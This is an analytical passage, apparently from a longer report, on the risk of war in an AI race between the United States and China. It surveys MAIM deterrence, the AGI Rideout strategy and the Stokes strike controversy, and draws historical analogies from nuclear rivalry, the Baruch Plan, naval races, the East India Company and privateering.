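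*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised a different problem, that retaliation in kind does little to deter the state that is behind in the race. If China wrecked the leading American project and the United States wrecked China's in return, China would have given up the weaker project and removed the stronger one. Mueller later compared this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen, which a losing state might be glad to do. To deter such an attack, the leader would have to threaten something more valuable than data centres, and the other side might not believe it would go that far. Even if MAIM restrains the leader as intended, it doesn't deter the follower from attacking a project that the leader considers harmless.

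The nuclear analogy also fails on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, but under MAIM it has to strike before the AI system it fears exists, based on a guess about what a training run will produce. If it strikes too early, it may hit a commercial product, and if it waits too long, the system may already exist. In April 2025 David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, argued that MAIM would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence.

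Publishing a clear red line, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would help with this, but Mueller notes that an opponent who knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it. Covert sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent because the rival has to know about the threat, yet the sabotage stays low-risk only if the rival can't tell that it happened. A government that has heard its enemies talk about sabotaging cooling systems might also mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack.

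Inspections would remove much of this uncertainty. But if they could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, states could use them to enforce an agreed limit and might no longer need MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force. Brundage suggests a middle course, in which a coalition first defines safety standards and then threatens those who violate them. States would then know in advance what would bring an attack, though it would be hard to get rivals to agree on the standards.

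### Restraint, resilience and riding out the race

Michael Mazarr, one of the critics from RAND, calls MAIM compelling but wants a world in which great powers don't threaten to attack each other over AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sets out his alternative, in which states would hold back from the most alarming projects (mutual restraint), show each other that they were doing so (assurance), and make their societies harder to hurt if someone cheated (resilience).

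In April 2026 RAND published a related proposal called AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, a force can "ride out" a first strike if enough of it survives to hit back, which makes striking first pointless. AGI Rideout applies this idea to AI. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive sabotage, and would develop ways to counter any new weapons an adversary's AI produced. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

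In the table of invented numbers, resilience cuts the chance that an attack works from 0.5 to 0.2, which leaves even a badly frightened leader with no reason to attack. Among real defences, Mueller lists decoys, hardened sites, active defences and spare capacity, but warns that a country pays for most of these up front, while an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Defence also deters only when attacking is expensive, and a hacking attempt may cost so little that a government will try it even with poor odds.

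AGI Rideout and MAIM give opposite advice on whether data centres should be left exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that exposure keeps the peace because no state can count on completing a bid for dominance, while AGI Rideout argues that it invites attack. Which is right depends on how a frightened rival would respond if it found that sabotage no longer worked. It might give up, in which case resilience would bring peace. It might also decide that only missiles would work, or that it had to act before the defences were finished.

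Reassurance could reduce the fear that motivates a preventive attack. Mueller suggests transparency or agreements to share technology, which would make the status quo more attractive than an attack. A promise to share the benefits of AGI would be hard to believe, for the reasons Fearon gave in 1995. Handing over something now, such as access to a data centre or to safety research, is more convincing because the leader can't take it back after growing stronger.

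### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The fear behind both preventive attack and MAIM is that superintelligence would leave other states defenceless. A nuclear power would be defenceless only if its nuclear weapons no longer protected it. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could bring this about by making the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could be located, by finding mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. They distinguish this from lesser "superweapons", such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear deterrent intact.

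Fearon disagrees in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence only if it gave its owner either the ability to destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither.

A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no chance of a realistic test. Simple arithmetic supports this argument. If an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher it is 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing a city or more. The defender can make the odds worse by using decoys or by choosing its moves at random, which no intelligence can predict. Fearon reports a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States,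 Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Nuclear states could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the enemy's country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Even a country that gained enormous growth and the world's best factories from AGI couldn't safely conquer a nuclear state. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Before nuclear weapons, a crisis was more like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won.

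If he is right, a nuclear power has less to fear from a rival's AGI than the commitment problem suggests, because the rival could not use its new strength to take what matters most. Nuclear weapons also make attacking more dangerous. In the last row of the table, an extra 15 percent risk of a nuclear war as bad as ruin adds 15 to the expected loss from attacking, and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

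Fearon's argument does not rule out every danger. AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. States that felt their deterrents weakening would build more weapons and might adopt riskier ways of controlling them. He admits to having no answer if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks there might then be worse problems than nuclear weapons. His countermeasures also take time, and the prospect of rebuilding a deterrent within five years would do little to reassure a government that feared losing it within a year.

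Nuclear weapons may deter a government that controls a superintelligence, but they do not stop a government from losing control of one. Fearon's argument, even if otherwise correct, therefore addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM.

Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of what it could do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to feel certain, but it gives no estimate of the danger, and Fearon could fairly answer that the same argument would justify fear of almost anything.

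Rendall and colleagues take a position between the two camps on preventive war. They doubt it will happen, but they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. The risk would be greatest if everyone could see that the rival's AI had begun to improve itself very fast, because the disbelief that makes war less likely today could then disappear within weeks.

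They consider losing control of AI more dangerous than losing the race or starting a war, and they recommend that the United States share its safety research even with China. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Similarly, the United States shared information about locks for nuclear weapons during the Cold War because it did not want an unauthorised Soviet launch. Sharing safety research would also signal that the United States was not trying to race.

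### What Jacob Stokes proposed

By late summer 2026, the idea of preventive attack had reached the news in garbled form. On 27 August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring a country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. The study's nine recommendations include running a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, setting up diplomatic channels with China about AI, and preparing to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first.

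Such an exercise is a way of studying a decision, and its players may well conclude that intervention would be a mistake. But Stokes also discussed attacks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and another suggesting that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to a French news article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* (2026), the study calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

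At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. He did not call for the United States to carry out such strikes.

Many headlines omitted that distinction. On 11 September the technology site TechRadar ran an article by Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, whose full headline attributes those words to the former official. An AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the option as a recommendation and reported that critics found it reckless.

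Planning for strikes can be criticised even when journalists describe it accurately. The arms analyst William Hartung objected that the United States would be attacking data centres because of how China might use them later. MAIM has the same problem of relying on guesswork. Preparations can also alarm the country they target. A Chinese official who read only the headlines would have had some reason to think an American attack more likely, and to look for ways to protect China's data centres or threaten American ones.

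## Historical analogies from rivalry between states

Theories of preventive attack explain why a government might strike, but not how often governments do, so writers on AI turn to history. States have raced each other for weapons before, and a few have attacked a rival's weapons programme before the rival could finish it. These episodes resemble the competition over AI in some respects, but they are useful guides only if the similarities include whatever caused their outcomes.

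### The nuclear arms race

The nuclear comparison is the most common. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman say this way of thinking is gaining influence in American politics. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The logic of MAIM also comes from nuclear deterrence.

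The United States began the original Manhattan Project in 1942 because it feared a German atomic bomb. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one, but the work continued, and the first test followed in July 1945. Similarly, in the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. The world's stock of nuclear warheads still grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s.

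In a collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps blames uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Uncertainty could easily lead to similar mistakes again, because it is unclear whether China is racing for the most advanced AI.

The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union became less dangerous as each grew confident that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. In a joint statement in 1990, the two countries promised to give priority to "highly survivable systems", so that neither would gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on this history for its plan to withstand sabotage.

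Other features don't carry over to AI. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but no comparable event would show that AGI had arrived. Nuclear weapons also came before nuclear power. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that scientists went from the theory of fission to a bomb in little more than five years, while the first nuclear power station opened only in 1951. Today's leading AI models were commercial products before armed forces adopted them, so a government that wants to limit their military use has to deal with a large civilian industry from the start. A warhead also can't pursue aims of its own, which is why Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a danger that earlier arms races did not have.

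### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Niall Ferguson compares 2026 with the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. By the spring of 2026 American companies had models that were exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and China had nothing to match them. Ferguson, who calls the analogy imperfect, thinks Xi Jinping might act before Washington can use this advantage.

Some Americans in the 1940s wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the military historian Gian Gentile (2000) found the idea in classified reports as well as public speeches. Planners expected any war with the Soviet Union to be total and saw no complete defence against bombers, so destroying the bombers first seemed logical. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini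 advised the United States to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the paragraphs containing this advice when they sent the report to President Truman, and noted that the decision was political.

General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy you. Under that definition almost any first strike is self-defence, and a frightened government could apply it to a data centre as easily as to a bomber base. In 1950 Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, but the argument for attacking persisted because the United States still had far more bombs. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) stated that America's effective superiority would never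 be greater and would almost certainly shrink.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study that the US Department of Defense later released, gives Americans' strong moral aversion to starting a war as the most important of several reasons why no attack came. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". The study also cites the diplomat George Kennan, whose view that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler made waiting look tolerable.

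An attack might also have failed. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. American officials also thought they had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

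All these reasons weighed against a strike, so nobody can tell which of them would have been enough on its own. This matters for AI because some no longer apply. An American strike would be far riskier now because China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1947. But planners in 1947 were considering total war, whereas a government today could try a deniable cyberattack, and a moral aversion to starting wars may not extend to that.

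Ferguson fears what the weaker side might do, but in the 1940s the weaker side, the Soviet Union, spied on the American project and built its own bomb rather than attack. Ferguson argues that China has an option Stalin lacked, because nearly all the most sophisticated chips come from Taiwan. Without invading or blockading the island, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on its imports and dare the United States to resist. That is a plausible way for a crisis to start, but the 1940s provide no evidence for it.

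### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed a plan to the United Nations to prevent nuclear competition. An international authority would own or control the world's uranium and every dangerous nuclear plant, and would inspect all other nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

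Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

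In 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. They concluded that radical schemes for international control can attract wide support, but that the support may be shallow and short-lived.

The dispute over what comes first would probably recur in talks about AI. The state in the lead wants inspections before it gives anything up, while the state behind suspects that inspections will keep it behind. Ferguson expects China to be more willing to negotiate than the Soviet Union was. He argues that Soviet leaders wouldn't discuss limits until they had caught up, but that China needs a deal now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it refused a deal. Some Americans would refuse one too. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China accepts the benefits of international agreements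 and evades their enforcement, so rules on AI would mostly disadvantage the United States.

Experts also disagree about whether inspectors would have a harder job than in 1946. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs plants that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, rather than try to control AI itself. The cartel would enforce standards such as watermarks or separate hardware.

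Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to stand apart from the civilian economy, as a nuclear weapons programme does. So far the most advanced models have come from companies that also sell chatbots, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument. A secret government project would fit the nuclear precedent better.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Israel and the United States have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes several times. In the same collection, Karl Mueller observes that states have already used or considered using nearly every method they might use against a rival's AI project, from subtle sabotage to missiles, against nuclear programmes. It is uncertain how much time the attackers gained in each of the best-known cases.

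| Attack | What happened | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, June 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad | Unclear: Iraq had no bomb ten years later, but might not have got one from this reactor either |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Malicious software, probably American and Israeli, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in Iran | Almost none to two years |
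| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, and the United States hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | A few months (early US intelligence assessment) to two years (Pentagon) |

The attack on Osirak may have backfired. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret programme. That programme ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Stuxnet broke centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After the 2025 strikes, international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Within a year the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

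An AI project would be even harder to end by bombing, because copies of a model's weights are easier to hide than uranium and the researchers' knowledge would survive the loss of a data centre. But a short delay could matter more. The American lead over China is measured in months, so an attack that set the United States back a year could put China ahead.

The largest difference is that none of these targets had nuclear weapons. A closer parallel may be the attack on China's nuclear facilities that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered in 1963 and 1964, before China could test a bomb, but never carried out. Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, without success, and Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. China tested its bomb in October 1964, and the United States came to accept it. Studying only the attacks that happened leaves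 out cases like this and makes preventive attack seem more common than it is.

In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper for RAND, Mueller used the history of nuclear proliferation and earlier power shifts to examine what might lead governments to attack AI programmes. He found that leaders who don't know what AGI can do may imagine the worst and strike, or may hesitate to risk a war over a danger they can't measure.

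### The Anglo-German naval race

In 2023 Henry Kissinger, who spent his last years warning about AI, likened relations between the United States and China to those of the great powers before the First World War. Germany began building a large battle fleet under naval laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Britain, which depended on the sea for food and trade, responded by building faster. In 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, which made earlier battleships obsolete.

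Those obsolete vessels included Britain's own, so its lead over Germany shrank. The leader in AI takes a similar risk whenever it introduces a new method that a rival can copy, because its lead in older systems then counts for less.

The public also pushed the government to build more ships. The Japan Times (2025) recounts that patriots took up the cry "We want eight and we won't wait". Winston Churchill joked that the Admiralty had demanded six ships, the economists had offered four, and the government had compromised on eight. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the war historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressure can drive such competitions as much as real strategic need. AI companies and their investors are in a similar position to the shipyards and patriotic leagues, since they also gain when a government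 believes it is falling behind.

The Anglo-German naval race is weaker evidence that arms races cause wars than it appears. By 1912 Germany had largely given up trying to match the British fleet and was shifting money to its army. In 1914 Britain still had roughly three modern battleships for every two German ones. The war began with a crisis in the Balkans, and the rising power that German generals feared was Russia, whose rearmament programme was due to finish around 1917. The political scientist Dale Copeland treats Germany's decisions in 1914 as a case of preventive war, though many historians disagree.

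Battleships had no civilian use, took years to build and were easy to count. The leading naval powers could agree on limits in tons in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because they all accepted that unit and the ships were hard to hide. AI has no comparable agreed unit and is easier to hide.

### Rising powers and Thucydides

The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War of 431 BC inevitable. The political scientist Graham Allison calls this pattern the Thucydides Trap. In a 2017 book he listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. By his count, 12 ended in war. He applied the idea to AI in the article *The clash of AI superpowers* (2020), and in 2023 he and Henry Kissinger called for AI arms control.

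Athens took decades to become a threat to Sparta, but AI that improved itself might shift the balance of power within months. By Fearon's reasoning, such a sudden shift would be more dangerous than most of Allison's examples.

The roles are less clear. China is the rising power in Allison's account, but the United States leads in AI, and an American breakthrough would suddenly strengthen the established power instead. China would then be in Sparta's position. The analogy therefore does not show which country would have more reason to attack.

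The figure of 12 in 16 also depends on Allison's choice of cases. Critics dispute whether some of them involved a rising power and a ruling one, and whether the wars were fought over that rivalry. Of the 14 cases from before the end of the Second World War, 12 led to war. The two later cases, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe since reunification, have not led to war between the rivals. Nuclear weapons may explain why the Cold War did not, but Germany's allies had little reason to fear it militarily, so the two peaceful outcomes may have different causes.

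### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have used statistics to try to determine whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 preceded by an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of opposing states as a separate case. A war of four countries against four contains 16 pairs of enemies, so the two world wars supplied many of the cases in which an arms race preceded war. Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983 with different rules for counting disputes and measuring military build-ups. He found that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data did not follow one.

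Both studies began with states already in a dispute. If an arms race made two rivals cautious enough to avoid confrontation, it would never enter the data, and arms races would look more dangerous than they are. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison looked instead at long-running rivalries, including years without a dispute. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite this work to support their claim that arms races can cause conflict.

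It is better evidence than the earlier studies, but it doesn't settle whether arms races cause wars. States build weapons when they expect to fight, so arms races would tend to precede wars even if the weapons themselves made no difference. Researchers can control for some other causes of war, but not for a government's private expectations. These studies also measured arms races by military spending or manpower. Most spending on AI is private, so the same method might miss an AI race.

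### Is "arms race" the right term?

In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers warned of a "global AI arms race" in autonomous weapons. According to CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the phrase became common among both supporters and critics of military AI. Others think it is inaccurate.

The AI researcher Katja Grace made the best-known objection in a 2023 essay for TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In a classic arms race, a side that stops building weapons loses, so both keep building and neither gains. Grace argues that with AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case hurrying is a mistake even for a selfish developer. She compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks someone else might, and that he can do it more carefully.

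Companies and governments behave as if they are in a race, but Grace argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, published on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet in April 2026, that this doesn't show their incentives reward racing. Champions can play chess as hard as they like in a tournament that only gives prizes for draughts. Cities might likewise compete to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or an enemy. The distinction between behaviour and incentives matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on everyone else, and to dismiss agreements as hopeless.

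This is another form of the disagreement over whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. If the AI itself poses little danger, Grace is wrong about the incentives, and the ordinary picture of an arms race fits better.

A second objection is that AI is a wide-ranging technology, like many earlier innovations. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) makes this point and recommends that countries worry about their place in AI's supply chains. In the Cambridge anthology, the project's director, Verity Harding, accepts that nations will compete over AI but warns that the language of an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, sees a competition to adopt the technology rather than an arms race in spending. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes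 up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget.

A technology can change who wins wars without being a weapon. In a document on international security, OpenAI argues that general-purpose advances have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Its example is the marine chronometer, a clock built for commercial navigation that let European navies reach places they could not threaten before. OpenAI benefits when governments see its products as strategically vital, but the historical point is sound. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, keeps the term "arms race" because he expects AI to reorder the sources of military power. Most of the money spent on AI is also outside the defence budget. Niall Ferguson cites projections that four American technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years.

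The critics have a good case that "arms race" is an inaccurate label, but leaders who believe they are in an arms race may sabotage a rival even if the belief is false. If Grace is right, though, such leaders could become less dangerous just by changing their minds, unlike the leaders of states whose interests really do conflict.

### What analogies can and cannot do

Past rivalries can reveal mechanisms that people might miss if they relied on theory alone. For instance, the Baruch Plan of 1946 gives reason to ask of any proposed AI treaty which side has to give something up first, and whether that side could recover if the other cheated, even if nothing else about 1946 resembles the present. Comparisons with trading companies and privateers point to other mechanisms, in which private groups start the conflict.

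Nobody can work out the probability of a war over AI from historical analogies, because the result depends almost entirely on which past cases they consider similar. People who disagree about AI also disagree about which cases those are. The chance of war would be 75 percent based on Allison's full list, but zero based on his cases since 1945. Wallace's figures give an 82 percent chance after an arms race, while Diehl's give about 25 percent. The cases that look most similar are also the fewest, so their outcomes are weak evidence. Even if war had been 50 percent likely in each of Allison's two cases since 1945, there would have been a 25 percent chance that both ended peacefully.

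## Historical analogies for companies, criminals and trade

Private companies and shipowners have sometimes drawn their governments into wars. Trading companies conquered foreign territory for profit. Privateers, who were shipowners licensed by their government, robbed foreign merchants, and the merchants' rulers retaliated against the privateers' country. Some writers see AI companies as successors to the trading companies and hackers as successors to the privateers. Others compare American limits on chip sales to China with the American oil embargo on Japan that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

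### The East India Company

A royal charter of 1600 gave the English East India Company a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and allowed it to wage war. Between 1756 and 1803 it conquered much of India, where it collected taxes, minted coins, ran courts and signed treaties. For much of the eighteenth century its head office in London had as few as 35 staff. The historian William Dalrymple compares the Company with today's technology companies in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times essay. He puts its army at about 200,000 men in 1803, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Gautam Mukunda of Yale, who draws the same comparison in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), gives a figure of 260,000.

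Even the East India Company's directors could not always control it. Richard Wellesley, who governed its Indian territories from 1798 to 1805, fought expensive wars that the directors opposed, and a letter from London took about six months to reach him. A government today can telephone an AI company's head office at any time, but AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into a foreign computer before anyone at the company knew what they were doing.

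In 1772 the Company ran out of money after a famine in Bengal and a collapse in its share price. Parliament felt unable to let it fail, because its shares supported British public credit and about 40 percent of MPs owned some. In 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million and let it ship unsold tea directly to America, where it undercut local merchants. Protesters in Boston threw the tea into the harbour. The colonists had resisted British taxes since the 1760s, so Dalrymple oversimplifies when he blames the rescue for the loss of 13 colonies. Still, the British government had treated a company's troubles as its own, and Washington might do the same if a foreign rival threatened to ruin America's AI companies, because AI spending now drives so much of American growth.

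Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773 but took over its territories and army only in 1858, after a huge uprising in India.

### What AI companies have instead of armies

No AI company has an army, collects taxes or governs territory. The American ones keep most of their staff and many of their data centres in the United States, within reach of its courts and police, whereas the Company's soldiers were thousands of miles from Parliament. A government could therefore take control of an AI company much more quickly. Dalrymple gives the example of Jack Ma, a founder of Alibaba, who criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. The authorities soon halted the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin.

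Technology companies do control services that governments need. In P2P Foundation's *Company-State*, the architect Indy Johar calls this kind of power "infrastructural". The best-known case comes from Ukraine, whose forces used Elon Musk's Starlink satellites to control drones and correct artillery fire after Russia destroyed their communications networks in 2022. That year Musk declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea because of the risk of escalation. His refusal reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. In this case a private citizen's decision limited the fighting, but another owner of such a service might be less cautious.

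An army that relied on one company's model to choose targets or defend its networks could face a similar refusal. Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink. The Pentagon is less exposed because it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, but the Pentagon still had the other three suppliers.

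Companies can also draw a government into their own conflicts. Egloff (2015) points out in *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* that the East India Company asked for the Royal Navy's protection when pirates made trouble for it in India. In 2009 and 2010, Google likewise asked the State Department and the National Security Agency for help when it suspected the Chinese government of breaking into its network.

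Egloff adds that modern technology companies sell to customers and governments all over the world, so they are less attached to their home countries than the old trading companies were. The East India Company made money from conquest, but a company that sells software in a hundred countries would mostly lose money in a war.

Other critics who cite the East India Company worry more about democracy than about war. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger compares the Company's gradual colonisation of India with the rapid entry of Musk's Department of Government Efficiency into American public life. She fears that democracies will end up ruled by "unelected digital sovereigns".

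### Privateers and pirates

A privateer was a private ship, or its captain, with a government's licence to attack enemy shipping and keep a share of the proceeds. A pirate did much the same without a licence. Egloff uses the different kinds of seafarer to classify hackers by how close they are to a government.

| At sea | In cyberspace | Relation to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Navies | Military hackers, intelligence agencies, contractors | Belong to it or work for it |
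| Trading companies | Large technology companies | Cooperate with it and ask it for help, but follow their own interests |
| Privateers | "Patriotic" hackers and some criminals | Serve its aims at their own risk |
| Pirates | Other cybercriminals | Work for themselves |

In 1243 Henry III of England licensed privateers to attack his enemies in return for half the profits, which was a cheap way to fight at sea. Merchants could get a similar licence, a letter of marque, even in peacetime. An English merchant who had lost goods to a French ship could attack any French ship until he had made up the loss. The new victims had usually done nothing to him, so they now had a grievance too.

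Governments found privateers hard to control. Some privateers attacked neutral ships, and others turned to piracy when a war ended. *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors* (Egloff, 2018) quotes Nigel Inkster, a former deputy head of the British intelligence service MI6, warning that privateers "can, sometimes, start wars". The War of Jenkins' Ear is one example. In 1731 the captain of a private Spanish ship, licensed to hunt smugglers, boarded a British merchant vessel in the Caribbean and reportedly cut off the ear of its master, Robert Jenkins. British campaigners used the story to demand war with Spain. The war began in 1739, although the two countries were also quarrelling over trade.

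Privateering lasted until the strongest naval power wanted to end it. By the 1850s Britain had a professional navy and a huge merchant fleet that privateers could rob, and it feared that the United States could turn merchant ships into raiders. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, the signatories gave up privateering, and in return Britain accepted that neutral ships could carry most enemy goods in wartime. The United States did not join, but the signatories closed their ports to privateers, who could then sell their captures only at home.

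A similar bargain over hackers looks a long way off. Egloff thought in 2015 that states might rely less on criminals as they built their own cyber forces, but he saw no prospect of an agreement soon. Hackers also don't need a harbour to sell what they steal, because they can sell data anonymously online, though governments can pressure the exchanges that turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

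Hackers also run fewer risks than privateers did. A privateer who picked the wrong target could lose the ship or die. Hackers can attack from another continent, and their own government may protect them even after investigators identify them. AI could further lower the barriers to hacking by letting people with little skill do it. Privateering once had low barriers too, and small fishing boats took part. After the insurer Lloyd's complained, the British government set a minimum size for privateers' ships.

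### Letting companies strike back at hackers

Some American politicians want to revive privateering for cyberspace. A 2019 bill would have let companies hack back at whoever attacked them, whereas under the later Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act the president would have named the targets, as Lawfare explained. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, which would let the president license private hackers to disrupt the foreign groups behind cyberattacks and seize their assets. Licence holders would post a bond, which they could lose if they broke the terms, and nobody could sue them for anything the licence expressly allowed. The president could require them to hand over up to 15 percent of what they recovered.

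Senator Mike Lee said in a statement from his office, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), that "digital privateers" would raid "cartels, cybercriminals, and foreign adversaries". The bill does not exempt foreign governments, so a licensed company could in principle attack hackers working for one.

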